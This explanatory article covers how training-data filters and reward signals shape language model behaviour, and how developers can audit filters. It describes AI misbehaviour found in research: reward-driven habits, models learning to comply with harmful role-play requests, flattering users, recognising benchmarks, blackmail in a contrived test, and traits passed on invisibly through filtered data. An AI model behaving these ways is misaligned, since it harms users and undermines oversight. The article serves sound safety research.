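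After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of this gap. To check whether training was also responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure measures how widespread the bias was, but not how much it raised scores.

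The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 5% with the instructions, they would rise from about 0.01% to 0.05% without them.

Fine-tuning could then reinforce the habit. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as training data, so answers that mention creatures could teach the next model to mention them more. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

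The evidence that the reward favored creature words is strong. The contribution of the reused answers is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't report training a comparison model without them, and GPT-5.5's training had begun before the company found the cause.

### Why "frog" was a poor filter word

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favored goblins, and it filtered out training data containing creature words. Because GPT-5.5 was already in training, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

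The search had turned up other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't give examples, but people have ordinary reasons to ask about frogs, such as biology homework and children's stories.

A keyword filter's precision also depends on how common the word already was. Suppose the habit added 100 unwanted uses each of "ogre" and "frog" to a dataset that already had 10 ordinary uses of "ogre" and 900 of "frog". Deleting every example with "ogre" would have a precision of 91%, compared with only 10% for "frog".

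A filter like this also leaves the reward unchanged. If the reward still favors creature words, the model could relearn the habit even after developers clean its fine-tuning data. OpenAI changed both the reward and the data, so its account doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

OpenAI found its faulty reward after users had noticed the results. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find such problems before preference training. The researchers work with Goodfire, which has a financial interest in showing that the paper's techniques work because it is building them into Silico, its commercial platform for model developers.

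The researchers studied Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's instruction data, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many "features". A feature often corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as a refusal or a passage of scripture. The researchers ran each pair's chosen and rejected answers through the model, grouped features that tended to be active together, and measured which groups were more active in the chosen answers. They predicted that preference training would strengthen the concepts those groups represented.

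They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, and compared its answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in changes between groups of features (R² = 0.9). A version that predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. Those changes were harder to predict because a kind of prompt often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

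The R² of 0.9 describes broad features of the answers, and the researchers measured it on prompts from Dolci itself. A rare behavior could be harmful without affecting the figure much, so an R² of 0.9 doesn't mean that the method finds nine out of ten problems.

In another test, the researchers deliberately rewrote 5% of the training examples to mention goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a set of standard tests, and the researchers could greatly reduce this by changing the training. Removing individual tokens worked for goblins but was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, which don't depend on particular words.

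### Compliance within a story

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* showed that Dolci contained many pairs of answers in which the label favored compliance when the model should have refused. In one example, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks a "rogue AI" to find a dealer who will supply a substance in discreet packaging. The chosen answer goes along with the story, and the rejected answer refuses.

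After DPO, models complied with more harmful requests. When asked to help with a thriller by describing how a character had illegally made a handgun fully automatic, the model refused before DPO and tried to comply afterward. The same decline in safety occurred in Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Goodfire used the Tulu 3 preference data for the 70-billion-parameter model, so the problem isn't limited to Dolci.

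Training on this data with DPO weakened appropriate refusals, but it also reduced false refusals of harmless requests, including the pseudo-harmful prompts in XSTest. Scores that penalize refusals in general would create preference pairs with this effect, but Goodfire doesn't trace how the labels came about.

Bhalla and colleagues had the most success with reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the reward:

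*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's improvement on general tests. Filtering the data could only keep the model from learning the unwanted behavior, while a large enough penalty could make the model safer than it was before DPO. But too large a penalty reduced the model's general ability.

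Four narrower problems persisted despite attempts to fix them. After DPO, the model invented more web links when asked for resources on sensitive topics, flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, got better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and became more willing to write questionable fan fiction. The best available method reduced each problem on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial.

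For the fan fiction, the researchers used regular expressions to remove matching examples from the preference data, but DPO still made the behavior somewhat more common. They later found a much larger group of similar examples in the instruction data, which the model had learned from before preference training. They attribute the increase to other preference pairs, perhaps ones rewarding ordinary fan fiction, that strengthened what the model had already learned.

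## When removing matching examples does not remove the behavior

In experiments from 2026, deleting the fine-tuning examples that matched a phrase filter had, for many behaviors, no more effect than deleting the same number at random. Developers who filter by phrase usually assume that a model learns a behavior from the examples that visibly show it, so deleting those examples should make the behavior rarer. The experiments support this assumption for some behaviors.

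### Seven behaviors of Olmo 3

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested the assumption on Olmo 3 7B, starting from the version that had finished midtraining but not fine-tuning. To save computation, they used a 1% sample of the Olmo 3 Think fine-tuning data, about 25,000 examples, and trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small addition to each of the large matrices that hold them:

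*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) · *BA*

Here *W*₀ is the original matrix, *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and α sets the size of the addition. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank *r*, limits how complicated the change can be. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 64, which Rosser and Lee used, adjusts 512,000.

They picked seven behaviors that changed during fine-tuning: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behavior, an LLM judge scored the model's answers to 100 test questions.

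They then ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior. One ranking came from an LLM judge that read every example, and another from a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. Other rankings were based on how fine-tuning had shifted those activations, or on gradient estimates of each example's influence (EK-FAC). For each ranking, they deleted the top 10% of examples, retrained the model, and compared it with a random-removal baseline. They repeated this with the top 25%.

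Except for refusal, targeted removal rarely beat random removal. Only about 50 examples (0.2%) paired the word "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting the 2,500 top-ranked examples didn't make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often. One apparent success, the probe for ethical frameworks, was probably an accident of training. That model had barely become an assistant, and it scored like the model before fine-tuning on the other behaviors too.

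When ranking examples, the judge was instructed to ignore their topic and look for indirect influences, such as deference or hedging, so the top 10% may not have included all 50 examples with the telltale wording.

The bold-text test doesn't have this problem. Rosser and Lee deleted every double asterisk, the mark for bold, from the training data, and the retrained model used bold in as many answers as before. The model must have learned to use bold earlier, or from something that usually accompanies bold text. This is their most surprising result, and someone should repeat it with other test questions and full-scale training before anyone relies on it.

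They also fine-tuned one model on only the coding problems and another on only the reasoning and science problems. All the behaviors except refusal still appeared, though bold text and emotional validation were less prominent. Coding problems rarely call for discussing politics, so the coding-only model can't have learned its liberal lean from many examples that visibly show it.

Refusal didn't increase in these narrow runs. When Rosser and Lee added the top 25% of examples ranked for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned and were more common than in the model trained on the full sample without its top 10%. So removing these examples reduces refusals, and adding them produces refusals. This agrees with Kim and Kim's finding that about 50 examples can turn an ordinary word into a cue for refusal.

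### A source that a filter can remove

To check whether the ranking methods had failed, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew the cause of a behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Fine-tuning on the financial advice causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had each ranking method pick 6,000 examples to delete.

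| What chose the 6,000 examples to delete | Finance examples deleted | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shifts | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| The true source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

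The judge had a precision and recall of 97.3%. (The two are equal because it deleted exactly as many examples as there were harmful ones.) The 163 finance examples it missed weren't enough to cause measurable misalignment. Random removal deleted half of the harmful examples, but they still made up half of the remaining data, and misaligned answers fell by only a quarter.

Filtering with EK-FAC removed more finance examples than the activation method did, yet the resulting model gave twice as many misaligned answers. Some of this difference could be noise. Some finance examples may also matter much more than others, and EK-FAC may be bad at finding them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimates of an example's influence on a language model corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing it.

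Bad rankings might therefore explain EK-FAC's failure on Olmo's behaviors. They are a poorer explanation for the failures of the judge and the probe, which did well on the finance data. But the finance test was much easier, because half of the data was harmful, it all came from one source, and it had a recognizable subject.

### Concentrated and diffuse sources

Some simple arithmetic shows why the two cases could differ. Suppose that *m* matching examples each push the model toward a behavior with strength *a*, and that the *n* other examples each push with strength *b*. A perfect filter that deletes every matching example leaves this share of the total push:

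*nb* / (*ma* + *nb*)

In the finance mix, the ordinary chats contributed almost nothing to misalignment, so *b* was close to zero and a good filter removed nearly all of the push. But if 50 of 25,000 examples match the filter, and each is 100 times as influential as each of the rest, deleting all 50 still leaves 83% of the push. If the behavior needs only a tenth of the push to appear at full strength, the deletion will have no visible effect. The influence of examples in real training doesn't add up this neatly, but the point about redundancy doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

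Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for why their filtering failed. The model may learn these behaviors from faint hints spread across all the fine-tuning data. Or the midtrained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona, a set of traits that appear together, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant-like data brings out all of them.

Rosser and Lee lean toward the persona explanation, and I think the evidence supports it for most of the behaviors. The developers of Olmo 3 reused some of the instruction data in its midtraining mix for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay,", a common opening in its training data, its scores moved toward those of the fine-tuned model without any fine-tuning, and for some behaviors the gap disappeared. Refusal didn't increase, which again suggests that fine-tuning actually teaches it.

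To test whether midtraining explained the failure, Rosser and Lee tried filtering for two behaviors on a pretrained model that had skipped midtraining, training it four times as long to make it a coherent assistant. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings, but still much less so than they had expected. Midtraining therefore probably explains part of the failure. Faint hints in the fine-tuning data or chatbot text in the pretraining data could explain the rest.

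The experiment was also small. By one measure, the LoRA model gave usable assistant-like answers 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% before fine-tuning and 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think. A brief, low-rank update may bring out an existing persona but lack the capacity to teach much that is new, which would make the persona explanation look better than it should. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that Olmo 3 7B's values changed a lot during instruction fine-tuning and preference training, but less during the reasoning-focused fine-tuning that Rosser and Lee sampled. Filtering might therefore have more effect in the stages that change the model more.

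### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a test that can better separate the two explanations. The company's interpretability team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 Olmo prompts, varying only which model had written the answers. They measured whether each resulting model doubted that the year was 2026, and whether it used blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

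Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. They mostly didn't when the answers came from the original Olmo data, which other developers' models had written. Almost any assistant-like data should have brought the traits out if they belonged to a general assistant persona, so here the answers mattered. (They may still have worked by evoking a specifically *Gemini* persona that the model had learned in pretraining.)

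The team then looked for the responsible prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. The table shows what happened to date confusion when they changed only the answers to those prompts.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo data | appears |
| Olmo data | Gemini's | largely disappears |
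| Prompts deleted | Gemini's | almost unchanged |

The pattern was similar for blackmail and the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. Gemini's answers to these prompts were enough to produce the trait, and another model's were enough to suppress it. A developer who had only tried deletion would have wrongly concluded that the prompts didn't matter.

A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with no example of how to treat a date, so it answers in whatever way fits the rest of Gemini's answers. A replacement example shows it what to do instead. Xue and colleagues' closely matched examples may have reduced false refusals for the same reason.

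Gemini's tendency to express distress when repeatedly told it was wrong was an exception. It depended more on the prompts than on who had written the answers, and the team did not identify the cause.

### Traits that pass through a strict filter

A filter can also fail when the data contains no visible trace of the behavior. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. A "teacher" model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every answer that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers and never sees the instruction. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favorite animal much more often than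 it did before training.

This filter is far stricter than a blocklist because it removes everything it doesn't explicitly allow. No word about cats can get through, so blocking a longer list of words wouldn't help.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarize it, if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on *any* output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small amount *d*, and let *J* describe how the model's output on some prompt changes as its parameters change. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference,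 its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*, and the overlap between that movement and *d* is

*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, whether the prompt is about cats or numbers. But we can't tell from this which of the teacher's traits will show up in the student's answers, or how strongly.

It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only received an instruction, because the teacher's parameters haven't changed. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) address that case in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They prove that, with unlimited unfiltered data and under mild conditions, no other instruction predicts the teacher's numbers as well as the one it received. They then searched for instructions that predicted real, filtered datasets well, and 18 of the 20 they recovered named the right animal. So the numbers contain information about the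 trait, but in a form that a person or a word filter wouldn't notice.

Some of that information is just how often the teacher used each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* describes replacing the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only these frequencies. The random sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, trace the effect to "divergence tokens", the 5 to 18% of tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. They also found that paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect.

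### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and in 1% after training at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The rank 32 rate fell to 13% when they removed the standard system prompt used in training. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters, didn't transfer animal preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer under full fine-tuning.

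If Nief and colleagues were right, most large developers could worry less, at least about models they fine-tune in full. But *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* challenges the claim with experiments on the same Qwen model. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank, but lower ranks need larger steps under their version of LoRA. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, models trained at low ranks picked up the trait from 10,000 examples.

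LoRA at rank 256 and full fine-tuning still didn't transfer the trait at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as its data grew toward a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones. In a separate experiment with preference data, higher ranks instead transferred the trait more strongly.

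Two other results count against the artifact claim. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in a 160-million-parameter model under full fine-tuning with the simplest standard training algorithm. Hu and colleagues could recover the teacher's trait even from data that had no effect on the student. Llama 3 models that barely responded to the usual LoRA training picked up the trait when the researchers trained only the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Whether a trait transfers seems to depend on how well the training method picks up information already in the data.

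So calling the effect an "artifact" is too strong, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile and that, on small datasets, it depends heavily on the LoRA settings. Full fine-tuning needs more data to produce the effect, but that isn't very reassuring, because datasets like Nemotron 3 Nano's have far more than a million examples. It is more reassuring that these datasets mix teachers and prompts.

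A shared starting point also matters a lot, although transfer can happen without one. In the Pythia experiments, 97% of students trained from the same model as their teacher showed more of the trait than any control model, and their median increase was 35 percentage points. Among pairs that differed in both starting parameters and data order, only 19% of students did so, and the median increase was 0.8 points. Google DeepMind argues that subliminal learning probably didn't cause its results, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting parameters. That argument is weaker now that transfer between different models is known to happen, but it is still somewhat persuasive because the effect is usually so small.

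Later work has also found side effects that survive keyword filters in more ordinary-looking data. Reading the data carefully may not help much either. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine learning researchers predicted how datasets would affect a model and were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Blaming a filter, or relying on one

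Suppose a chatbot keeps presenting both sides of settled questions, and its developer finds 500 fine-tuning examples that do the same. The filter that let them through may not be to blame, because the model might have behaved this way without them, as Olmo did after training on nothing but code. To find out whether the examples are necessary, the developer has to delete them, retrain, and compare the result with a model retrained after removing random examples instead. Testing whether they are *sufficient* requires adding them to data that doesn't produce the behavior. Rosser and Lee ran both tests for refusal, so their evidence is strongest there.

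If a behavior remains after the matching examples are deleted, those examples may still have contributed to it. Google DeepMind found that deleting the date prompts made almost no difference, but replacing their answers made a large difference.

The same reasoning applies to good examples that a filter deletes by mistake, such as the WizardLM answers that asked for missing information. Rosser and Lee's results make it less certain that a model trained on the remaining data would guess more often, because a model that already has a habit of asking might keep it. But asking for missing information is a way of not answering, similar to refusal, which was the one behavior that clearly responded to filtering, so the model might instead lose the habit. The case for blaming the filter is stronger for harmless prompts misrouted into safety data, because those examples teach refusal itself.

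Filtering is most promising for preventing a behavior when the behavior's source is known, easy to recognize and not duplicated elsewhere. The finance data met all three conditions, and dangerous biology in pretraining data came close enough for filtering to work. A habit that a reward signal keeps producing does not meet them, so OpenAI had to remove the reward behind its models' goblin habit as well as filter the data.

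When a trait comes from a teacher model, keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them may work better than removing matching examples. That worked for date confusion and blackmail, and Schrodi and colleagues' results suggest that mixing teachers would weaken subliminal transfer too. The new teacher will have its own traits, which the developer would also need to test for.

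## Checking a filter before and after training

A developer can find a filter's common mistakes by having people read a few thousand examples, which costs far less than training a model. It takes more work to find rare mistakes, or to learn whether any of the mistakes change the model's behavior.

### Preparing the check

Before running the filter, the developer should write down what it is supposed to catch, including some difficult cases. "Remove refusals" is too vague for a filter like WizardLM's, because it doesn't specify whether an apology followed by a request for missing text counts as a refusal. Without a written standard, people checking the results will each apply their own. The two students who judged web sentences for Stranisci and colleagues agreed only moderately.

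The developer should then keep the rejected examples, along with the word, pattern or score that caused each rejection. This record can quickly expose a bad entry in a word list. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) ran HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words, on 154 refusals written by a Llama model, and it flagged all of them. The software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was in the dictionary. Without that entry, HurtLex flagged fewer than a quarter of the refusals.

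Next, the developer draws one random sample from the removed examples and another from the kept ones. The developer can estimate the filter's precision from the removed sample but needs the kept sample to find what the filter missed. Someone should shuffle the samples together and hide the filter's decisions, because a labeler who knows that the filter rejected a page may look for something wrong with it. Two people should label some of the same pages to measure how often they agree.

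### A worked example

Suppose a filter for harmful text removes 100,000 of 1,000,000 web pages. Readers check 400 of the removed pages and 2,000 of the kept ones.

| | Pages | Pages checked | Harmful pages found | Estimated harmful pages in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 100,000 | 400 | 60 (15%) | 15,000 |
| Kept | 900,000 | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) | 1,800 |

The estimated precision is 15%, and the estimated recall is

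15,000 / (15,000 + 1,800) ≈ 89%

The developer has to scale each sample up before combining them, because each kept page in the sample stands for 450 pages and each removed page stands for 250. Of the 64 harmful pages that the readers found, 60 came from the removed sample, so using the unscaled counts would overstate recall at 94%.

The precision estimate is fairly reliable, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 19%. The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on only four harmful pages found in a sample of 2,000. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.51%, or between 490 and 4,600 harmful pages among the 900,000. Even if the figure of 15,000 harmful removals were exactly right, recall could be from about 77% to 97%.

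### Why rare misses need large samples

When misses are rare, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how many misses the readers find, and hardly at all on how many harmless pages they read along the way. If they find *k* misses, chance variation in that number is about √*k*, so the relative error is about

√*k* / *k* = 1 / √*k*

With four misses, the relative standard error of the miss count is 50%. Reducing it to 10% takes 100 misses, and at a miss rate of 0.2%, readers would have to check 50,000 pages to find that many. At a minute per page, this is more than 800 hours of reading. The interval for recall would then narrow to about 87 to 91%.

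Finding no misses is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a share *p* of the kept pages is harmful, the chance that *n* random pages are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A sample of 2,000 pages with no misses is therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,350 harmful pages in the example.

A developer can find misses faster by having an LLM judge pick out suspicious pages among those the filter kept. Suppose it picks 9,000 of 900,000. Reading these may turn up plenty of examples that help improve the filter, but the other 891,000 could still contain harmful text that both the filter and the judge overlooked. If people read a sample of 1,000 of those and find nothing, the 891,000 could still include about 2,700 misses. So a judge helps find misses, but showing that few remain also requires people to read a large sample of the pages it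 cleared.

Labeling errors also matter more here. A reader who wrongly marks one harmless page in 1,000 as harmful would add about two false misses to the sample of 2,000, which is a large error when the example has only four misses. A second person should therefore reread every page counted as a miss.

### Finding out who bears the errors

The developer can use the same two samples to compare error rates across topics, dialects and languages. Suppose that 34 of the 340 harmless pages in the removed sample are in a regional dialect, and that the kept sample has 20 harmless pages in that dialect. These counts scale up to about 8,500 harmless dialect pages removed and 9,000 kept, so the filter removed 49% of them, compared with 8% of the other harmless pages. A developer who looked only at the removed sample might miss this difference, because dialect pages are only a tenth of the mistakes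 there.

The dialect figure is rough because it comes from a few dozen pages. A developer who already suspects a problem should sample extra pages in the dialect, enough to estimate its error rate separately.

Kashif and colleagues give a real example of errors concentrated in one group. They audited a rule for removing refusals from bias test results. Researchers often discard refusals because they contain little to score. The rule removed any answer that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. It filtered test results rather than training data, but developers use similar phrases to clean fine-tuning sets.

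The researchers collected 360 answers from three small models. The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions and asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to them. The rule flagged 67 answers. One researcher read these without seeing which model had written them or which pattern had matched, and judged 63 to be refusals, so the rule's precision was 94%. All four errors came from prompts about North Koreans. Each was a substantive answer with one of the rule's phrases in the middle.

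| | Prompts about Americans | Prompts about North Koreans |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 20 | 47 |
| Actual refusals among them | 20 | 43 |
| Precision | 100% | 91% |
| Substantive answers wrongly flagged | 0 of 160 | 4 of 137 |

The overall precision of 94% does not show this difference, but four errors are too few to establish a pattern. If the errors were spread at random among the substantive answers, all four would involve the same nationality about 13% of the time.

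A second set of 360 answers, about practical decisions such as whether to help someone with housing, provides clearer evidence. The Llama model wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe in 20 of its refusals, all about North Koreans, and the original rule matched only the straight apostrophe. The rule therefore caught all 33 refusals about Americans but only 38 of the 58 about North Koreans.

Before the researchers fixed the apostrophe, the model appeared to refuse prompts about North Koreans 15% more often than prompts about Americans, but the real difference was 76%. Checking only the flagged answers would not have revealed the error, because the missed refusals had not been flagged.

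### Training the comparison models

After checking the data, the developer trains at least three models in the same way: one on the unfiltered data, one on the filtered data, and, as a baseline, one on data with random pages removed that are similar in length to those the filter removed.

Suppose the unfiltered model scores 70 on a test of understanding a dialect, the filtered model scores 60, and the random-removal model scores 68. Having less data lowered the score by two points, and which pages the filter removed lowered it by another eight. Without the random-removal model, the developer would have attributed the whole ten-point drop to which pages were removed. The control matters for fine-tuning too, since targeted deletion often had no more effect than random deletion in the Olmo 3 experiments.

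These three models still don't show whether the filter's mistakes caused the damage. In the worked example, 85% of the removed pages were harmless, but the model might have lost the ability because the filter removed the other 15%. Training a fourth model with the harmless pages carefully restored would help settle this. If it recovered most of the eight points, the mistakes probably caused the loss.

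The error breakdown should determine what to test. For example, the tests should include medical questions if the filter removes medical pages, and prompts with missing information if it removes apologies.

A developer needs nearly 700 different prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false refusals from 10% to 15%, if the results are independent. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts. Repeating the training with different random seeds helps show how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to the filter. Developers can afford to do this for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

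Developers should keep refusals in the results and report them separately for each group. When Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back into their bias tests, most scoring methods still failed to detect the unequal treatment. Two LLM judges rated most refusals as unbiased, so the measured gap between nationalities shrank. A polite refusal looks harmless on its own, and a judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect that the model refuses one group more often.

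### Alternatives to deleting

If a filter makes too many mistakes, a developer can add a second check that reviews the flagged pages in context, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Idahl and colleagues' labeling model would take about an hour on one H100 to process the 100,000 pages removed in the worked example.

Suppose the second check restores 95% of the harmless pages and 10% of the harmful ones. Precision rises from 15% to 76%, and recall falls from 89% to 80%. The check can't catch the 1,800 harmful pages that the first rule missed. It could also perform worse than this on real pages, as with the second stage of Anthropic's weapons filter, so it needs its own audit.

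Tagging keeps a flagged page and adds a marker at the beginning, such as a label for toxic text. The model learns to predict different text depending on whether the marker is present, and the developer leaves the marker out when people use the model. Tagging needs almost no extra compute, and a wrongly tagged page still teaches the model about its subject. But a tag that often appears on harmless dialect pages could teach the model to avoid writing in that dialect. Tagging is also a poor choice for dangerous knowledge, because the model still learns it and a user might be able to extract it.

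Rewriting keeps an example but changes the part that causes trouble. It takes more compute than labeling because a language model has to write a new text instead of a short label. It can also introduce mistakes or turn dialect into standard English, so the developer would have to check the rewritten pages as well.

There is good evidence for rewriting refusals. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful prompts with refusals. In one version of the data, they added an explanation, written by either the model itself or GPT-4, before each refusal. With GPT-4's explanations, Llama 2 70B's compliance with XSTest's safe prompts rose from 64% to 96%. It still complied with at most 1% of the harmful prompts on two tests, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

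The explanations models wrote for themselves were less effective, and for Gemma 2 9B they raised compliance with harmful prompts by about three points. Kim and Kim got their best results by dropping the refusal statement. But rewriting doesn't correct misrouting. If the safety data includes a harmless question, the rewritten example will explain why the question is dangerous, and the model may learn a bad reason as well as a bad refusal. Si and colleagues selected their 200 harmful prompts carefully, so this is less of a concern in their experiment.

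Adding contrasting examples, like the matched harmless prompts Xue and colleagues used, is more direct. But someone must write or generate a new set for each safety dataset, and the developer should then check that the model still refuses harmful prompts.

Publishing a filter's code lets other people find its errors, as happened with C4's word list, but spammers can then adjust their pages to pass the filter. Releasing the rejected pages could also spread the harmful text that the filter was meant to remove, so a developer could instead publish only the code and let outsiders run it on Common Crawl.

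### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer general-purpose models, including open-source ones, in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must include a general description of the measures taken to keep out content that is illegal under EU law, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers. Developers don't have to reveal details of their internal practices, and the template explicitly excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable.

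Quality classifiers, word lists for legal profanity and phrase filters that remove apologies therefore don't belong in that part of the summary. Another field comes closer to covering them. If a developer used only part of a large public dataset, the summary must give the general approach to selecting that part. The template counts Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets, so a developer who filters them for quality should arguably mention the filtering there. The template has no matching field for pages that a developer collects with its own crawler.

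The template does not cover a filter's error rates or the amount of text it removed. The size of the training data is measured after filtering and given in very broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

Compliance has improved since the start of 2026. In January, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four documents labeled as public summaries, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that tracks the summaries, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but didn't have it.

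The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. These grades are weak evidence about filtering, because they measure how well a developer answers the template's questions. A developer could earn full marks for data processing without describing a quality classifier.

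Some summaries leave out even the measures the template asks for. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, xAI's summary for Grok didn't name any relevant measures in its section on removing illegal content. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

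California's law covers filtering more broadly but requires less detail. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* requires developers to say whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and why. This would include quality filters as well as filters for illegal content. On this point, OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions only unspecified steps to reduce personal information and "a variety of techniques to process our datasets" that improve performance and accuracy.

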